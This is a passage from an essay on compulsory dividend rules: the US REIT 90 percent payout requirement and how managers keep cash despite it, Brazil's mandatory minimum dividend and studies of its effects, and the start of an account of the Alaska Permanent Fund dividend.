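The rate has hardly changed in 65 years. Congress set it at 90 percent in the law that created REITs, effective for tax years beginning after 31 December 1960. According to the amendment notes in the Internal Revenue Code, a 1976 law raised it to 95 percent for tax years beginning in 1980 or later. A December 1999 law restored the 90 percent rate starting in 2001. The U.S. Code's *Taxation of real estate investment trusts and their beneficiaries* still set the rate at 90 percent when checked in February 2026. For a REIT with taxable income of 40, the minimum dividend rose from 36 to 38, then returned to 36.

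Congress copied the 90 percent from the rules for mutual funds, which pool small investors' money to buy stocks and bonds. The Senate Finance Committee's *Real Estate Investment Trusts* (1956), a report on an earlier REIT bill that did not become law, explains the reasoning. A mutual fund that distributed at least 90 percent of its ordinary income already paid tax only on what it kept. The committee thought people who pooled their money to buy buildings should get the same treatment. It wanted to give small investors advantages that normally only the rich had: a spread of properties, expert advice and a share in projects too large for any of them alone. It also hoped to draw private money into housing, offices and factories at a time when people were complaining that mortgage money was scarce.

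The concern in the report was that an ordinary business might use the new form to escape corporate tax, so the bill barred a trust from operating its own buildings. The payout test fits the same concern, because the tax treatment was for "conduits" that passed income from tenants to investors, and a company that kept most of its income would not be one. The report does not discuss managers who hoard profits.

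Bauer, Eichholtz and Kok (2007), in *Corporate Governance and Performance*, conclude that Congress did not adopt the rule to protect shareholders, and call its effect on agency costs "merely a favorable side-effect." The 1956 report supports this conclusion. Congress wanted to help small investors by giving them access to property and a lower tax bill, not by protecting them from managers, which may explain why the rule tightly restricts some of the manager's cash but not the rest.

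### The cash that depreciation leaves behind

Suppose a REIT collects 100 from its properties after running costs and pays 20 in interest, leaving 80 in cash. For tax purposes, it can also deduct 40 for depreciation, an allowance for the gradual wearing out of its buildings. This deduction doesn't reduce its cash, because the REIT paid for the buildings years ago.

| | Cash | Taxable income |
| --- | --- | --- |
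| Property income | 100 | 100 |
| Interest | −20 | −20 |
| Depreciation | 0 | −40 |
| Total | 80 | 40 |
| Minimum dividend, 90 percent of taxable income | 36 | 36 |
| Left with the managers, before corporate tax | 44 | 4 |

The REIT has to pay out 36, which is 90 percent of its taxable income but only 45 percent of its cash. The managers decide what to do with the other 44. They can repair roofs, repay debt, buy another building or pay a larger dividend.

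Some of that money is not available to shareholders, because buildings wear out, but tax depreciation usually overstates the wear. The owner of an apartment building writes off its whole cost over 27.5 years, and Oh and Verstein note that Congress made the schedule faster than actual depreciation to encourage investment. If true wear in the example is 15 a year, the REIT's real income is 65, and the minimum dividend is about 55 percent of it.

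Capital gains are another large omission from the income to which the 90 percent rule applies. A REIT that sells a building for 50 more than its tax cost can keep the gain, pay 10.5 in tax and reinvest the remaining 39.5. Its shareholders report the 50 on their own tax returns and get credit for the tax the REIT paid, but they receive no cash from the sale. This suits shareholders who want the REIT to buy another building, but not those who were counting on a payment.

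Bauer and colleagues tested whether the remaining cash matters. They compared companies' governance scores with their later market value relative to assets, from 2003 to 2005. The scores came from Institutional Shareholder Services, which rates companies on 61 aspects of how they are run, including the board, the audit and executive pay. Across more than 5,000 US companies, better-governed firms were worth more relative to their assets. The researchers found no such relationship among about 220 REITs as a whole, but did find it among those with low payouts.

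One would expect this if a high payout partly substitutes for a good board, since oversight matters less when managers have little spare cash. But the evidence covers only three years, and REITs with low payouts may differ in other ways, such as growing faster. The evidence also suggests that the legal minimum alone does not provide the protection, since the low-payout REITs had to meet it too.

Many REITs pay more than the law requires. Bauer and colleagues cite several studies that found payouts above 90 percent of net earnings. In the example, a REIT could pay out 60 of its 80 in cash, which is 150 percent of its taxable income, and have 20 left for repairs. The dividend of such a company depends on what its investors expect, and the legal minimum only limits how far it can be cut.

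### Oh and Verstein's theory of the REIT

REIT managers have unusually secure jobs, and the payout rule limits how much of the company's profit they can keep. Oh and Verstein argue that investors want the whole arrangement, and that each part makes another necessary. Most writers have instead treated both features as drawbacks that investors tolerate for the tax break.

Oh and Verstein begin with why owners of buildings do not sell them. A seller owes tax on the difference between the sale price and the building's cost after depreciation, so nearly the whole price of an old building may be taxable. An owner who keeps the building until death avoids the tax on that gain. Their simplified example is Leona Helmsley, whose interest in the Empire State Building was worth about $1 billion. She would have owed about $300 million in tax if she had sold it, and she held it until she died.

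In 1992 lawyers devised a way around this. A REIT sets up a partnership, and the owner gives her building to the partnership in return for units in it. She generally owes no tax at that point. She can later exchange the units for REIT shares or cash, a few at a time, and pay tax only on the units she exchanges. Meanwhile, she has a stake in many buildings instead of one.

This creates a conflict between her and the people who bought REIT shares for cash. If the partnership sells her building at a profit, everyone shares the profit, but she alone owes the tax on the gain built up before she joined. Paying off a mortgage can also leave her owing tax. If the partnership repays a $500 million loan on the Empire State Building, she could owe $150 million.

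Managers therefore have to balance the two groups. If they always side with the cash investors, owners will stop contributing buildings, but they cannot run the business if they avoid every action that triggers a contributor's tax. Oh and Verstein argue that managers can balance these interests only if neither group can fire them.

REIT managers are very hard to fire. The tax rule against concentrated ownership already makes a takeover difficult, and company charters restrict ownership much more tightly. Most large REITs are incorporated in Maryland, whose law lets them cap the shares any one investor may hold. The cap is usually below 10 percent, and a purchase above it is void. Oh and Verstein know of only one successful hostile takeover of a REIT.

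A failed takeover shows how this protection can cost shareholders money. In 1996 Manufactured Home Communities, a REIT run by the property investor Sam Zell, offered $26 a share in cash for another REIT, Chateau Properties, whose shares were trading at $23.25. Chateau's chairman had contributed property to the partnership, and press reports put his tax bill at more than $4 a share if the deal went through. The board refused the offer and Zell gave up. Chateau then merged with another company, which left the cash shareholders with shares worth about $21.

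Oh and Verstein defend the refusal, arguing that owners would stop contributing buildings if boards acted against their interests. But the chairman was also protecting himself from a large tax bill at the cash shareholders' expense. A shareholder who wanted the $26 had no practical way to overrule him.

The payout rule limits the damage that such managers can do. They cannot stop paying dividends and use the profits to build an empire, and the limits on REITs' business keep them from moving into unrelated industries. To grow, they have to persuade investors to buy new shares or property owners to contribute buildings. Easterbrook's argument for making managers return to the market for capital therefore fits REITs much better than ordinary companies, which seldom sell new shares. Publicly traded REITs raised more than $126 billion from investors in 2021.

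The last part of this theory explains the tax deduction. An ordinary company can delay the tax on dividends by delaying the dividends, and if it waits about 12 years, its shareholders pay a lower effective rate than a REIT's shareholders do. A REIT cannot delay its dividends this way, so without the deduction it would be at a serious disadvantage, and few companies would accept the payout rule.

### How well the theory holds up

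The timing supports Oh and Verstein's argument. The total market value of REITs was roughly flat from 1960 to 1991, then grew rapidly after the first partnership structure appeared in 1992. By 1997, more than 80 percent of public REITs used that structure.

Their best evidence is that investors ignored the master limited partnership. This is a publicly traded partnership that, like a REIT, can hold property without paying corporate tax. Unlike a REIT, it can pass losses to its investors and has no compulsory payout. If investors cared only about tax, they should prefer it. Yet Oh and Verstein found just two such partnerships worth over $1 billion that were arguably in real estate. One ran amusement parks and the other ran cemeteries, and neither business could have qualified as a REIT.

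A partnership agreement could promise payouts, but investors would have to monitor the manager and sue if he broke the promise. Investors in a REIT can rely on the tax office for much of this monitoring and enforcement.

The boom has other explanations. In 1993, about when growth took off, Congress made it easier for pension funds to own large stakes in REITs. Tax-exempt investors also dislike partnerships, which can leave them with taxable business income and extra paperwork. Oh and Verstein reply that few institutions took stakes above 10 percent after 1993, and that partnerships thrive in oil and gas despite the same tax problem. These are fair replies, but pension money may still have mattered a great deal.

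It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the payout rule. Every REIT has the rule, the ownership limits and the tax deduction at the same time, so nobody can compare REITs with and without a compulsory payout. Oh and Verstein overstate the rule's force when they describe REITs as "prohibited from reinvesting their profits." In the depreciation example, the managers could reinvest more than half of the cash without asking anybody.

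### Paying the dividend in shares

A REIT can also meet the 90 percent test without paying much cash. It offers each shareholder a choice between cash and new shares but limits the total cash. If requests for cash exceed the limit, the shareholders who made them get part of their dividend in shares. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats the whole amount as a dividend, so all of it counts toward the minimum.

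The IRS first allowed REITs generally to pay part of the required dividend in stock in December 2008, when credit markets had frozen and REITs were struggling to refinance their debts. At least 10 percent of the dividend had to be in cash. The IRS extended this temporary relief in 2010. In 2017 it made the option permanent for publicly traded REITs, with a minimum of 20 percent in cash. It lowered the minimum to 10 percent again for part of 2020, during the pandemic, and from late 2021 to mid-2022.

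A REIT with a minimum dividend of 36 can therefore pay as little as 7.2 in cash under the 2017 ruling, or 3.6 when the lower limit applies. It keeps the rest and issues new shares instead. The new shares do not make up for the missing cash, because if all shareholders receive them in proportion to their holdings, each owns the same fraction of the same company as before.

She still owes tax on the whole dividend. At the top federal rate of 29.6 percent, the tax on 36 is 10.7, which is more than the 7.2 she and the other shareholders receive in cash. She can sell the new shares to cover the tax, but in a crisis like 2008 she would sell at a very low price.

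The emergency argument is good because a REIT that cannot borrow might have to sell buildings at the bottom of the market to pay its dividend, which would hurt its owners. That argument is harder to make for the permanent 2017 ruling, which applies in good years too. The option weakens the rule more than any cut in the rate Congress has made, and the tax office created it through rulings rather than a vote.

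### Fees to outside managers

At first, REITs had to hire an outside company to run their properties. Congress relaxed this requirement in 1986, and by 1999 a REIT could choose whether to manage itself. A REIT deducts an outside manager's fee before calculating its taxable income, so the payout rule does not apply to the fee.

Capozza and Seguin (1998), in *Debt, Agency and Management Contracts in REITs*, compared the two arrangements using 298 yearly observations of 75 REITs from 1985 to 1992. About a third of the observations came from REITs whose outside adviser earned a fee based on assets or property income. After adjusting for movements in the REIT market, they found that shareholders in these REITs earned about 7.1 percent a year less than shareholders in the others.

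Externally advised REITs did worse because they paid more interest. They borrowed more and at higher rates, which sometimes exceeded the return on the new buildings. Their properties earned about the same as those of other REITs, and their overheads were not significantly higher, so advisers' fees don't appear to explain the gap.

Capozza and Seguin trace this to how advisers earned their fees. Sixty-five percent of the contracts with outside advisers included a fee based on total assets, and 62 percent included one based on property income. Neither measure subtracts interest, so an adviser earns more by borrowing to buy a building even when the loan costs more than the building brings in.

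Suppose an adviser runs the REIT from the earlier example for a fee of 0.5 percent of assets. He borrows 200 at 10 percent to buy a building that earns 8 percent. Property income rises by 16, interest by 20 and his fee by 1, and the new building adds 5 in depreciation. Taxable income falls from 40 to 30, so the minimum dividend falls from 36 to 27. The cash left after that dividend rises from 44 to 48. The adviser has obeyed the payout rule, but the owners are poorer, his fee is higher and he controls more money.

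The study is old, and the externally advised REITs were smaller, so they may have faced higher interest rates for other reasons. But once Capozza and Seguin accounted for the difference in interest rates, they found that having an outside manager had no further effect on how the market valued a REIT. This suggests that the problem was the fee contract more than outside management itself.

The only hostile takeover Oh and Verstein describe was of CommonWealth, a REIT with an outside manager. The investors who attacked it said that its managers had collected $336 million and arranged $2 billion of deals with related parties while the share price halved. Shareholders removed the board in 2014. The payout rule had not prevented what the investors complained of, and ending it took a campaign by very rich people who could buy only 9.2 percent of the shares.

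### Giving up the status

Managers who find the rule too restrictive can give up the company's REIT status. *The Determinants of Organizational Form Changes* (Damodaran, John and Liu, 1997) covers 128 changes of legal form by US real estate companies between 1966 and 1989. In 112 of them, the company moved to a form with fewer restrictions, usually from a REIT to a business trust or an ordinary corporation, and in the other 16 it moved to a form with more.

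In 58 of the 128 cases, the company had three straight years of losses and an event such as bankruptcy or missed interest payments. All 58 moved to a looser form. Their average dividend yield, the year's dividends as a percentage of the share price, fell from 12.68 percent to 0.07 percent, and all but two stopped paying dividends.

These firms had no taxable income, so the payout rule set no minimum dividend for their managers to escape. They mostly wanted other freedoms, such as entering new businesses or restructuring their debts. Until 1976, REITs, unlike corporations, also could not carry losses forward to reduce later tax bills.

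Midland Mortgage Investors Trust, which lent money for construction, followed this path. By April 1975, 43 percent of its investments were earning nothing. That year its shareholders let the trustees give up REIT status, partly so the trust could use its tax losses and have more freedom with foreclosed property. In 1981 it sought to become a corporation, with a new name and a focus on property development.

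The healthier companies are a better test of whether owners lose their dividends. Among those that moved to a looser form, the average yield fell from 4.31 percent to 1.27 percent, and more than 70 percent stopped paying dividends. Companies that moved to a tighter form raised their yield from 2.61 percent to 10 percent. So the legal form and the dividend change together, although a company may change form because it already plans to cut its dividend.

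Shareholders did not obviously suffer from the looser forms. Share prices did much worse than expected in the two years before such a change and slightly better in the two years after. But an investor who bought a REIT to live on the dividend would still have had to sell shares or find another source of income. The data also end in 1989, when REITs were a small and often troubled industry that had yet to boom.

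The table applies these moves to the example REIT, which starts with 80 in cash and 40 in taxable income. The last column is what remains after the minimum payout and 21 percent corporate tax.

| Case | Minimum dividend | Part due in cash | Corporate tax | Cash left with managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REIT pays in cash | 36 | 36 | 0.8 | 43.2 |
| REIT pays 20 percent in cash, the rest in shares | 36 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 72.0 |
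| REIT pays 10 percent in cash, the rest in shares | 36 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 75.6 |
| Outside adviser adds costly debt | 27 | 27 | 0.6 | 47.4 |
| Company becomes an ordinary corporation | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 71.6 |

A REIT that pays 80 percent of its dividend in shares keeps slightly more cash than it would if it gave up REIT status and paid no dividend. This comes at the expense of its shareholders, who owe tax on shares they did not ask for.

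### Why the rate has lasted

The tax law of July 2025 left the 90 percent rule unchanged but made two related rules more generous. It made permanent a deduction, due to expire after 2025, that lets investors deduct 20 percent of qualifying REIT dividends from their taxable income. Mauck (2026) explains how this works for a large REIT fund in *$10,000 in VNQ Dividends Can Qualify for a 20 Percent Deduction*. The law also raised the share of its assets that a REIT can hold in taxable subsidiaries from 20 to 25 percent, starting in 2026. These subsidiaries pay corporate tax and can keep their remaining profit, so the change lets managers hold slightly more money outside the payout rule.

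The rate has probably survived mainly because breaking the rule costs the company so much. The company reports its taxable income and dividends on its tax return and loses the deduction if the dividends are too low, so no shareholder has to notice a missed payment, hire a lawyer or persuade a judge. A manager who kept an extra 1 in cash would have to explain to the owners why the company now owes 8.4 in tax.

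Investors also buy REITs for the income, and a REIT that regularly needs new money has to keep them satisfied. Congress therefore has little reason to lower the 90 percent minimum, because the managers who might ask for a cut depend on investors who would dislike it. Many REITs pay more than the minimum, which fits this explanation.

But the rate may also have lasted because managers find it tolerable. Depreciation lets them keep much of the cash, they can retain capital gains, and the IRS has let them pay dividends mostly in shares when cash is short. If the rule had required them to pay out 90 percent of cash flow, with no exceptions, managers would have had much more reason to fight it, and some REITs might not have survived it in 2008.

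## Compulsory dividends in company law: Brazil and the countries like it

The 90 percent rule applies only to companies that chose to become REITs. In an ordinary US company the board decides whether to pay a dividend, and courts almost never overrule it. In most other countries shareholders vote on the board's proposal, which does little to protect the others when one shareholder controls the vote. Brazil and a few other countries require companies to pay out part of their profit even if the controlling shareholder would rather the company kept it.

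### The dividend a court ordered

The famous American exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. In 1916 the company was earning about $60 million a year and had a surplus of about $112 million. Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the shares, announced that the company would stop paying special dividends and put the money into cheaper cars and a huge new plant. The regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, about 2 percent of profit, would continue. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 percent and were building a rival car company, sued.

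The court ordered the company to pay a special dividend of about $19.3 million, including $1.9 million to the Dodges. But it let Ford build the plant, because judges are not business experts. Ford had hurt his own case by testifying that the company had made too much money and should share its gains with the public. A manager who said only that he was saving for expansion would probably have won.

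Dodge v. Ford is consistent with Goshen's finding that no US court in a century had made a management-controlled public company raise its dividend. Ford was a private company with a handful of owners, one of whom ran it. The court also ordered only a single payment, which gave the Dodges no right to a dividend the following year.

### How Brazil calculates the minimum

Brazilian shareholders had a similar problem before 1976. A 1940 decree gave them a right to a dividend but set no minimum, as an association of investment analysts noted in the economy ministry's report on a public consultation, *Relatório Tomada de Subsídios Seae 02/22 sobre Flexibilização do Dividendo Obrigatório* (2022).

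The danger in Brazil came more from controlling shareholders than from hired managers. Under the 1976 law, a company could issue up to two-thirds of its capital as nonvoting preferred shares, so someone who held half of the voting shares could control it with about 17 percent of the capital. Such a shareholder would receive only 17 reais from a dividend of 100 reais. If he instead moved the 100 reais out through a deal with another firm he owned, he would gain 100 and lose 17 as a shareholder, leaving him 83 ahead. A 2001 reform lowered the limit on nonvoting shares to half of the capital, but only for new companies and those going public.

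The payout rule is article 202 of Law 6,404 of 1976. Ministério da Economia's *Parecer SEI Nº 13665/2022/ME* (2022), an opinion in which the ministry argued for loosening the rule, reproduces the text. Each year shareholders are entitled to the share of profit set in the company's statutes, its founding document. If the statutes are silent, they are entitled to half of adjusted profit:

adjusted profit = net profit − addition to legal reserve − addition to contingency reserve + contingency reserve released

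The legal reserve takes 5 percent of net profit each year until it reaches 20 percent of the company's share capital. The contingency reserve covers probable future losses that the company can estimate. With a net profit of 100 and no contingencies, adjusted profit is 95, and a company whose statutes do not specify a dividend must pay half of that, or 47.5.

The law is looser than the 25 percent minimum that writers often describe. The 25 percent limit in article 202 applies when a company whose statutes set no rate amends them to add one. Otherwise the statutes can set any rate above zero, provided they define it precisely and do not leave minority shareholders at the mercy of management or the majority. The oil companies Petro Rio and Enauta each chose 0.001 percent. At that rate, a company with a net profit of 1 billion reais would owe its shareholders a total of 9,500 reais.

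Yet in one survey the ministry cites, 89 percent of 287 listed companies had chosen 25 percent, and only 2 percent had chosen less. Two other articles of the law give companies reasons to choose that figure. Article 152 lets a company's statutes give managers a share of profits only if they also set the dividend at 25 percent or more, and managers can take that share only for years when shareholders receive the dividend. Article 17 lets nonvoting shares trade publicly only if they carry at least one of three advantages, one of which is a right to share in a dividend of at least 25 percent.

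Linking the managers' bonus to the owners' dividend discourages managers from withholding the dividend, because they would lose money too. But lawyers disagree about whether shareholders can vote managers a profit share even when the dividend is withheld, and a company can replace the profit share with higher salaries or stock options. The companies with near-zero rates avoid article 17 by issuing only voting shares.

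### Legal ways to pay less

A company can limit the compulsory dividend to the profit it has realised. Some of its profit may be unrealised, such as a share of a subsidiary's profit that it has booked but not received in cash. It puts the rest of the dividend in a reserve and adds it to the first dividend it declares after the money arrives, unless later losses have used up the reserve.

The broadest exception applies in any year when management tells the shareholders' meeting that the dividend is incompatible with the company's financial situation. A public company must also send its reasons to the securities regulator, the Comissão de Valores Mobiliários (CVM), within five days. The unpaid profit goes into a special reserve, and the company must pay it to shareholders as soon as its finances allow, unless losses absorb it first. Lawyers have argued over whether "financial situation" means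 only a shortage of cash or something wider.

Most private companies can pay less, or nothing, if no shareholder at the meeting objects. A 2021 law for start-ups went further by letting the meeting set the dividend freely in private companies with revenue of up to 78 million reais whose statutes do not specify one. Preferred shareholders must still get any fixed or minimum dividend due to them. The law also allowed the CVM to relax the compulsory dividend rule for smaller public companies.

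The table shows what a company with a net profit of 100 owes in each case.

| Company's position | Minimum dividend for the year |
| --- | --- |
| Statutes silent | 47.5 |
| Statutes set 25 percent | 23.75 |
| 25 percent, with 10 added to the contingency reserve | 21.25 |
| 25 percent, but only 15 of the profit realised | 15 |
| 25 percent, but management declares the dividend incompatible with the company's finances | 0, with 23.75 owed later |
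| Statutes set 0.001 percent | 0.00095 |

Companies also have to justify keeping the rest of their profit. They can retain it in a reserve whose purpose and limit are set out in their bylaws, or under a capital budget that shareholders approve, usually for up to five years. They must distribute as dividends any profit that fits none of the permitted reserves. The combined total of most of these reserves cannot exceed the company's share capital.

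Article 202's minimum dividend did not help minority shareholders in the 2024 dispute at Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, because the dispute was over profit above that minimum. Management proposed putting part of the profit into a "capital remuneration" reserve created by the company's statutes (Bon and Beloch, 2024, *Retained dividends reignite debate over the allocation of corporate profits*). After protests, the federal government, the largest shareholder, changed the proposal and had the company pay out half of what remained after the required allocations. Petrobras had a published dividend policy, but Bon and Beloch point out that a policy approved only by the board does not bind the controlling shareholder.

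A Brazilian company that pays too little faces no tax penalty comparable to a REIT's automatic loss of its tax status. But its preferred shareholders gain votes if it fails to pay their dividends for three consecutive years, or for a shorter period set in its statutes, and they keep those votes until it has paid what it owes. A controller with 17 percent of the capital could lose control of the company this way. Shareholders don't have to sue to get these votes, but the rule doesn't help them in a company that has issued only voting shares.

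### Chile, Colombia, Greece and Venezuela

Research on compulsory dividends usually covers four other countries alongside Brazil. In Chile, public companies must pay at least 30 percent of net profit unless holders of all the issued shares agree otherwise, so the holder of a single share can insist on the dividend. Colombia's commercial code requires 50 percent, but shareholders with 78 percent of the shares at the meeting can approve a different amount. A minority there needs more than 22 percent of those shares to insist on the dividend.

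Greece kept its 35 percent minimum when it rewrote its company law in 2018. According to a summary the Ministério da Economia cites, a special majority of shareholders can cut it to 10 percent. Venezuela's 1998 capital markets law required listed companies to distribute half their net profit, at least partly in cash. A new securities law replaced it in 2010, and the current rate is harder to establish. In 2022 the ministry still counted all five countries as having compulsory dividends.

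It also objected, correctly, that no theory explains the different percentages, but that does not show that the right percentage is zero. The voting threshold for waiving the dividend probably matters more than the percentage, since a controlling shareholder can easily meet some thresholds alone.

### What happened to dividends in Brazil

Martins and Novaes (2012), in *Mandatory dividend rules*, tested whether the Brazilian rule raises dividends and whether it makes investment harder. The article followed Martins's master's thesis, *Do Mandatory Dividend Rules Protect Minority Shareholders?* (2010). The data cover nonfinancial companies listed on Bovespa, the São Paulo stock exchange, from 2005 to 2009.

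The thesis reports that 42 percent of companies paid less than their statutes called for. Its chapter on the law, *Regras de Dividendo Mínimo Obrigatório*, gives the average as 35 out of 83 companies a year. The comparison uses net profit before the legal adjustments. A company that obeys the law by paying exactly 25 percent of adjusted profit is therefore counted as falling short, because it pays only 23.75 percent of net profit. As a result, the 42 percent figure overstates how many companies avoided the rule.

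More worryingly, *Mandatory Dividends in Brazil* (2014), a blog summary of the published article, reports that 21 percent of profitable companies paid nothing. They used the law's exception, which lets managers withhold the dividend if they judge that the company needs the money. Few did so year after year, which the summary attributes to the threat of preferred shareholders gaining votes. By contrast, Martins found no company that used a contingency reserve between 1994 and 2009, perhaps because the broader exception made it unnecessary.

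Despite this, Brazilian companies paid more than American ones, with an average dividend yield of 2.29 percent against 1.38 percent. Counting share buybacks, which were larger in the United States, raised the American figure to 1.9 percent. But only 57 percent of the Brazilian companies paid a dividend, against 67 percent of the American ones. In both countries profitable companies were more likely to pay, and in Brazil payments fell more sharply as profits declined.

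Martins and Novaes conclude that the rule helps explain the higher yield. It probably does, but two other things may also have raised it. Brazil did not tax dividends in those years, so shareholders had more reason to want them. And because yield is the dividend divided by the share price, it rises if investors distrust a company's controller and pay less for its shares, even when nobody receives a larger dividend.

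### Were the low payers saving for projects?

A company that skips its dividend to build a profitable factory may be serving its owners well. Martins compared profitable companies that used the exceptions with other companies and found little evidence of this. Companies that paid more were larger and more profitable, and seemed to have better investment opportunities, judging by their market value relative to assets, whereas in the United States the companies with the best opportunities typically pay no dividends.

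The low payers did not invest more either. In the second quarter of 2009, companies paying less than their statutory rate added 7.2 percent to their fixed assets, while those paying above it added 8.5 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that the low payers were saving for projects. From 2005 to 2008, skipping the dividend did not raise a company's investment the next year.

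The exception was the credit crisis. Among companies with above-median debt, those that paid no dividend in 2008 invested more in 2009. The cash they had kept was apparently useful when banks stopped lending.

Martins concludes that low dividends seem to let controlling shareholders dilute the minority's claim on the company's cash. Martins infers this by elimination, without tracing money from any company to its controller, and leaves the link between unpaid dividends and expropriation to later research. A company can also keep cash to repay debt or survive a bad year, which would neither show up as investment nor harm the minority.

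### The dispute over investment

Vancin and Kirch (2020) reached a very different conclusion about the rule's cost in *Mandatory dividend and corporate investment*. They used 212,595 yearly observations of companies in 47 countries from 2000 to 2016. They matched companies in the five countries with compulsory dividends to companies elsewhere by size, industry, year, cash flow, investment opportunities, national income and legal protection for investors.

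Companies subject to the rule invested less, by 1.3 percent of their assets. Average investment in the sample was 5.1 percent of assets, so Vancin and Kirch put the reduction at about 25 percent. When they compared Brazil only with Russia, India, China and South Africa, the gap was 2 percent of assets, or almost 40 percent of average investment.

They explain the disagreement by noting that most listed Brazilian companies pay more than the minimum. The rule does not constrain these companies, so Martins and Novaes, who pooled them with companies paying only the minimum, could have missed harm to the second group.

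This is a fair criticism, but the estimated effect looks too large for the rule alone to explain. A Brazilian company that pays 23.75 percent of its net profit would have to earn 8.4 percent of its assets for the dividend to reach 2 percent of assets. Even then, the rule would explain the whole gap only if the company would otherwise have paid nothing and invested all the profit it kept. Companies with losses owe no dividend. Retained profit can also help a company borrow, so the effect on investment could exceed the dividend, but that would have to be true of a great many companies to explain the estimate.

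None of the five countries adopted or repealed its rule during the study, so Vancin and Kirch could not compare the same companies before and after a change. They controlled for national wealth and investor protection, but expensive credit or political instability in those countries could also have reduced investment. Only 3.6 percent of their observations came from the five countries.

*Profit distribution and regulation*, which covers only Brazil, separates companies by what they paid. The researchers read 2,768 sets of minutes from shareholders' meetings to find what each company owed and approved, then analysed 1,654 payout decisions by 293 companies from 2008 to 2015. They assumed that companies paying only the minimum were short of finance, and predicted that the rule would reduce these companies' investment.

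Their test did not support the prediction. A higher mandatory dividend was associated with lower investment only among companies that paid more than the minimum. These companies could have cut their dividends if they had needed the money. The researchers suggest that the association may be misleading because the same managers decide both dividends and investment.

They put more trust in the stock market's valuation of cash. Investors valued an extra real of cash more highly in companies that paid only the minimum than in those that paid more, which suggests they expected the minimum payers to use it well. This is also evidence against the view that minimum payers are mainly hoarding money for their controllers, since investors should discount cash they expect controllers to take. But the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level in one version of the test and not significant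 in another.

According to both Brazilian studies, companies short of credit can have good uses for the money. Neither study shows that the rule reduces investment across the whole market in ordinary years, and the multi-country estimate is too uncertain to show whether it does. Vancin and Kirch suggest a lower minimum in recessions, when credit is scarce, and a higher one in booms, when companies have more cash to waste. That would fit the evidence better than a fixed rate, but someone would have to decide when a recession had begun, and controlling shareholders would lobby the people making that decision.

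A mandatory minimum dividend can also conflict with protecting creditors. During the pandemic in 2020, regulators in many countries restricted bank dividends so that banks would keep enough money to absorb losses. Brazil's National Monetary Council could forbid only dividends above the mandatory minimum, because its regulations cannot override a law.

### If the courts are weak, why would the rule work?

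All five countries have legal systems of French origin. La Porta and colleagues see the compulsory dividend as a substitute for the stronger shareholder rights found elsewhere, but a country whose courts cannot stop a controlling shareholder from looting a company may not be able to make him pay a dividend either.

One reply is that a percentage is easier to enforce. To prove that a controller sold the company an overpriced warehouse, a minority shareholder needs documents, valuations and a judge willing to work through them. She can check a 25 percent dividend against the published accounts. But once management declares that the company cannot afford the dividend, the percentage no longer binds, and she has to argue about business judgment, much as the Dodges did. The controller can also reduce the dividend by reporting less profit, as with any payout based on profit.

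The Brazilian evidence supports both sides. For a thesis, Martins searched the CVM's published cases and found none challenging the dividends of companies in the sample. Martins takes this as a sign that the companies were acting legally, but we would also expect to find no cases if the regulator seldom looked. Gomes, in an undergraduate paper on Brazil's protections for minority shareholders, found court enforcement slow and unpredictable. Yet most profitable companies did pay, which suggests that the rule does not depend mainly on lawsuits. The bonus clause and the threat of new votes work inside the company, without a court acting first.

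Better governance may reduce the need for a compulsory payout. Brazil's exchange has a listing segment, the Novo Mercado, with stricter rules, including a ban on nonvoting shares. *Regulatory Dualism as an Alternative Trust‐Enhancing Mechanism for Dividends and Debt* reports that joining it reduced companies' dividends and debt. The researchers see this as a sign that owners who trust the company need less of the protection that dividends and debt provide. In a 2024 thesis reviewing similar evidence, Farinelli suggests that better governance could be a step toward relying less on a mandatory dividend.

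That may be right for investors who choose between listing segments. But a company that has only voting shares can set its dividend close to zero with no risk that preferred shareholders will gain votes. Lower dividends in the Novo Mercado could mean that shareholders are content to wait, or that fewer rules force companies to pay.

### The attempt at repeal and the new dividend tax

In late 2022 the economy ministry consulted the public on a plan to let company statutes set the compulsory dividend at zero. The plan would have removed every reference to 25 percent from the law and cut the rate that applies when a company's statutes don't specify one from 50 percent to 20. The ministry relied heavily on Vancin and Kirch's estimate that the compulsory dividend cuts investment by a quarter, and thanked both researchers for their help.

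The responses recorded in the Ministério da Economia's report largely followed the respondents' interests. The listed companies' association and the insurers favoured more freedom. The Brazilian Institute of Corporate Governance and associations of investors and analysts opposed the change, arguing that the law was already flexible enough because a company can set a tiny rate or use the exceptions. The ministry replied that nobody had refuted its evidence on investment, and attached a draft bill. The mandatory dividend was still in force in June 2024, when Bon and Beloch described it.

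The analysts also warned that if Brazil began to tax dividends, companies would tend to stop paying them unless the law set a minimum. Law 15,270 of November 2025 has since introduced a 10 percent withholding tax, effective January 2026, on dividends above 50,000 reais a month from one company to one resident individual. Most small shareholders receive less than that, but a controlling owner who holds his shares personally will often receive more. The tax therefore gives him, but not most small shareholders, a reason to keep profit in the company, and company statutes that set the minimum payout at 0.001 percent will not prevent him from doing so.

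## The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend

Alaska's legislature wrote its own payout rule and decides each year whether to follow it, unlike a Brazilian controlling shareholder, who has to work within a law he did not write if he wants to keep more of the profit. Since 1982 the state has paid most residents, children included, a yearly dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a pool of invested oil money worth about $85 billion in mid-2025. Until 2016 a formula in state law determined the amount. The formula is still in the law, but in 2026 each recipient got less than a third of what the formula would have paid.

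### What the constitution protects

In the mid-1970s Alaska expected large oil revenues, and Governor Jay Hammond wanted to keep politicians from spending some of the money. According to *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, a 2017 Alaska Supreme Court ruling on the dividend, he believed the money belonged to future Alaskans as well as present ones because oil runs out, and he wanted to curb wasteful spending. He proposed saving 10 percent of the state's mineral revenue, including production taxes. The legislature raised the share to at least 25 percent but excluded production taxes. Voters approved the resulting constitutional amendment in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to a forum summary by Commonwealth North.

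The amendment has two sentences, neither of which mentions a dividend. The first puts at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund and lets the state use the principal only for income-producing investments. The second sends the fund's income to the general fund, the state's main budget account, "unless otherwise provided by law."

The fund has two accounts, the principal and the earnings reserve, which its managers invest together. The legislature can spend the earnings reserve through the ordinary budget, but it cannot spend the principal without another constitutional amendment. The reserve holds the fund's realised income, meaning dividends, interest, rent and the profit on investments it has sold. By mid-2025 more than $93.7 billion had gone into the reserve, according to *Understanding the Fund*, a guide from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation,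 the state body that manages the money.

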